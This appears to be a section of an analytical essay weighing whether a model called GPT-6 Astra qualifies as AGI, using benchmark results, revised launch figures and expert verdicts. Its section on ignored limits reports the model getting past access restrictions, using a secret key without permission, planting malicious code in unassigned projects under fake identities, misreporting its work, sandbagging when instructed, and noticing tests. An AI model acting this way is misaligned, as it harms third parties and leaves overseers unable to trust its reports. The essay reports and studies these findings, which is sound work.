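One of OpenAI's internal tests allows a rough comparison with people. It consists of 41 real bugs in research experiments, which experienced researchers had taken hours or days to fix. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its report on the model's safety and abilities, gives Astra a score of 78.05%, or 32 of the 41 bugs. The test was bound to favour the researchers, because they had already fixed all the bugs in it. A system that can fix most of those bugs is clearly useful, but Astra's score was below the level that OpenAI uses as a sign of "High" capability in AI self-improvement.

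Independent tests of office work gave a less flattering picture. Artificial Analysis runs GDPval-AA v2, which covers workplace tasks from 44 occupations. According to TNW, Astra's rating on what appears to be this test was about 80 Elo points lower than Sol's. Elo ratings come from chess, and on the usual scale a model rated 80 points lower should win

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{80/400}}\approx 0.39$$

or 39% of comparisons with its predecessor. On another test, of long-running knowledge work, Astra gained about 80 points, which would mean winning 61%.

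Artificial Analysis also found that Astra did worse than Sol at banking support, scientific programming in Python and reasoning over long documents. Both models scored 61 on its overall index, but Artificial Analysis has since replaced that version of the index with one that has harder tasks and more private questions.

Astra improved greatly at some kinds of work and got worse at others, so it's risky to infer from a good result on one office test that it would do well in most jobs. But this unevenness doesn't show that Astra is worse than people at most jobs, because these tests compare it with other models.

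### Invented facts and revised figures

OpenAI's launch post gives a hallucination rate of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol on an internal test. The 4.2% probably isn't comparable with the 5% limit in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, which applies to SimpleQA's factual questions. OpenAI's test may instead measure how often a model misdescribes its own capabilities, since the post says elsewhere that Astra is three times less likely than Sol to do this, and 12.2% is about three times 4.2%.

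The figure also changed after publication. According to TNW's summary, Fortune compared archived copies of the post and found that the first gave Astra's rate as 4.2%, a copy from later that day gave 2%, and the figure then returned to 4.2%. Fortune found changes to five metrics in all, including some for rival models. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy use the term "benchmaxxing" for rerunning tests under different conditions until the number improves. They complained that the system card doesn't give the number of questions in the hallucination test.

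That omission matters. If a test has $n$ independent questions and the true error rate is 4.2%, the standard error of the result is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.042\times 0.958}{n}}$$

With 100 questions, the standard error of the 4.2% rate is 2.0 percentage points, so chance could easily explain a drop to 2%. With 1,000 questions, it is 0.6 points, and a drop that large would probably have another cause. Outsiders can't tell which case applies without knowing the number of questions.

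Not every revision is suspicious. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the model version, the software around it and the run. Vincent Sunn Chen, of the AI company Snorkel, said that scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch, and suggested that companies should say what they changed. A draft that OpenAI sent to journalists gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, which was later changed to 99.9%. Both figures appear in ARC Prize's table, at different levels of effort, so OpenAI may simply have switched to the better one. The higher score is legitimate evidence of what Astra can do, but a less useful guide to what a user will get.

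On 22 September OpenAI also openly corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, because it had set up the test incorrectly. The corrected score on the version for clinicians is 64.7, compared with 60.5 for Sol.

The best independent figure on invented facts is Artificial Analysis's hallucination rate, which fell from 92% for Sol to 51% for Astra. This is a big improvement, but when Astra failed to give a right answer, it still gave a wrong one about half of the time.

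OpenAI's system card also reports a test on conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for factual errors. Astra made substantially fewer errors than Sol, but OpenAI warns that these conversations are unusually prone to error and don't show how often Astra errs in ordinary use.

All these false statements are errors under any norm of conduct. They count against Astra's judgement about when to answer, and under the ten-domain definition they could lower its score by at most 4 points.

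### Limits that Astra ignored

OpenAI also tested whether Astra respects restrictions. Most of the figures in the table come from tests that OpenAI designed to provoke bad behaviour, so they don't measure how often Astra behaves badly in ordinary use.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a refusal by the program that reviews its commands | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for a way past a warning or an access restriction | 64% | 19% |
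| Attacked a forbidden target during a very hard hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in workplace software, under the default rules about asking permission | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Took a seriously misaligned action in simulated coding work at OpenAI | 0.135% | 0.063% |

OpenAI has since rerun slightly updated versions of the first three tests, and Astra still made no attempts in the first or the third.

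Looking for a way past an access restriction breaks a norm, but it isn't a mistake about the facts. In a society that valued finishing the job above asking permission, nobody would object to it. It can also be done skilfully, as one of the coding cases shows. Asked to investigate duplicate notifications, Astra found a secret key in a service's settings and used it without permission to read Slack messages as that service. An engineer might object strongly to this, but not because Astra was incompetent.

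Astra's false reports about its own work are harder to classify. On coding tasks that OpenAI chose to tempt models into dishonesty, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra did. If Astra reports that it checked a program when it did not, the report is an error, because it is false in any society. But if Astra had access to the record of its actions, it could have told the truth, so it is also misaligned by the test that OpenAI once applied to Codex.

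OpenAI's claim that Astra never exceeded its authority, which Live Science reported, holds only for particular tests. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which it seemed to have internet access, but everything outside the exercise was simulated. Astra sometimes attacked open-source projects that were not its assigned target, using fake identities and useful contributions to win developers' trust before trying to add malicious code. It did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

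Astra could evidently stay within its limits, since it nearly always did when the instructions were clear. It also had some grasp of the problem, because it always considered what was in scope in the runs that the institute examined most closely. This suggests that it interpreted its permission too generously, which OpenAI says is also a common cause of misalignment in coding work. Lack of ability is a poor explanation, and the deception took considerable skill.

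Astra often considered that the exercise might be a simulation, and was sometimes right. If it attacked only because it had correctly worked out that nobody could be harmed, the results are weaker evidence of how it would behave in a real network. The institute is still investigating this.

The same doubt affects the favourable results. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one simulated task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But in up to half of Apollo's samples, Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

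OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra better aligned than Sol but harder to monitor. Astra has more control over its written reasoning, and when OpenAI instructed it to do badly on a test without being caught, it sometimes could. A poor score could therefore in principle be deliberate, whereas Astra can't solve a problem by pretending to. But OpenAI reports this only when it gave such instructions, so the finding is not a reason to discount Astra's low score on AutomationBench.

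### One attempt and several

OpenAI reports one result that shows how consistent Astra is. In SRE-Bench, a model has to work out what a program does without seeing its source code. Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks with a single attempt and 99.2% within four, so the extra attempts recovered about 93% of what it had missed. Sol went from 55.9% to 68.7%, recovering only about 29%. Most of Astra's failures on this test were therefore slips on tasks it could solve, while most of Sol's look like limits of its ability.

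The security company Irregular found that Astra solved nine of ten longer hacking exercises at least once, but its average success rate was 59%. A client who could make only one attempt would care more about the average.

Nobody seems to have published tests of other kinds of consistency in Astra: whether it gives the same answer to two wordings of a question, whether its probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to 1, or whether it keeps a correction it has accepted. There also seem to be no published tests of whether irrelevant details like Oliver's small kiwis mislead it, or of how well its stated confidence matches its accuracy. Diario TI rightly points out that a missing evaluation is different from a demonstrated inability, but it would be just as wrong to assume that Astra would pass.

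### How much the successes and failures weigh

Some of Astra's successes are hard to explain away. Mathematicians had known for over a decade that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 246 apart, and Julia Stadlmann recently lowered the figure to 240. OpenAI says that Astra helped lower it to 186. If the proof is correct, Astra can't have copied it from its training text, although "helped" leaves open how much people contributed.

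Other successes are weaker evidence than they seem. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks models to turn known flaws in a web browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. OpenAI suspects that earlier exposure to those flaws inflated the score. In one task, Astra failed with the flaw it was given, then succeeded with a different one it recalled. On 20 flaws from the previous three months, its success rate was 39.0% according to the launch post and 31.5% according to the system card. Memory doesn't explain the whole gap between these results and the ExploitBench score, because the two tests use different scoring and some of the recent flaws may not permit a full attack.

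The many ARC-AGI-3 levels that Astra was tested on are all puzzles in the same format. Astra's results are strong evidence that it can learn such puzzles, but they should not count as hundreds of separate demonstrations of breadth. Its weak results on office tasks should also be interpreted cautiously, because without human scores nobody knows how surprising those failures would be in a general intelligence.

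No one has yet given Astra and people the same tasks, drawn at random from everything a stated definition of AGI covers. Until someone does, any precise odds that Astra is an AGI would depend mainly on guesses about failure rates. The record supports the narrower claim that Astra learns some unfamiliar tasks at least as efficiently as people do, performs at a very high level in mathematics and programming, and does complex office work unreliably. Its invented facts and unauthorised actions are serious for anyone who uses it, but they affect the judgement less than the shortage of comparisons with people does.

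### What the published verdicts disagree about

The consultancy Forrester classifies Astra as an early form of "competent AGI", according to Diario TI. Its analysts judge Astra on learning, collaboration and building tools. They concede that its learning lasts only for a session, that it collaborates unreliably and that it needs close supervision. A critic could accept all these observations and still reject the classification, so the disagreement with Forrester is mostly about the definition of AGI.

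The AGI Society thinks the published evidence doesn't yet justify saying that Astra has reached AGI. According to Diario TI, the society's review separates direct tests of Astra from estimates and from results for earlier systems, and lists abilities for which it found no comparable evidence. The society's dispute with Brockman is therefore partly factual, since new tests could change its verdict. It also disagrees with Forrester about how much has to be tested before anyone uses the term AGI.

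Gary Marcus argues that announcing AGI without first defining it muddies the debate, and that Astra falls short of conventional definitions, Expansión reports. He accepts that Astra has advanced in areas such as programming, but sees no evidence that its abilities are general enough. Scoring Astra on the ten-domain definition, which Marcus put his name to, could test part of his argument.

ARC Prize does not dispute the scores, since it published both of them. Mike Knoop, one of its founders, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". Given ARC Prize's definition, the missing evidence concerns all the human skills that its games don't test. Reuel and Hardy, by contrast, doubt that OpenAI's published figures represent how Astra normally performs, and that doubt would remain under any definition.

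Brockman's claim is easiest to defend if AGI means the ability to learn unfamiliar tasks quickly, and hardest if it means outperforming people at most paid work. The table applies each definition to the evidence available at the end of September 2026. "Open" means the necessary test or comparison is missing.

| Definition | Most relevant evidence | Verdict on Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | No published imitation game | Open |
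| Universal intelligence | Strong results in games, mathematics and programming, but nobody can calculate the score | Probably high, but the definition has no pass mark |
| Skill-acquisition efficiency | Fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels | High for one kind of game, but the definition has no pass mark |
| Any human skill, learned as efficiently as people learn it | The same games, and little evidence about other skills | Not shown |
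| OpenAI's charter | Mixed results at office work, without human scores | Not shown |
| Levels of AGI | Broad abilities, but no agreed list of tasks | At least "Emerging"; "Competent" is open |
| Ten-domain score | No published score, and learning that lasts only for a session | Open, but probably below the required 100% |
| At least 50% on every task | 41.4% on AutomationBench | Fails if the list includes those workflows |
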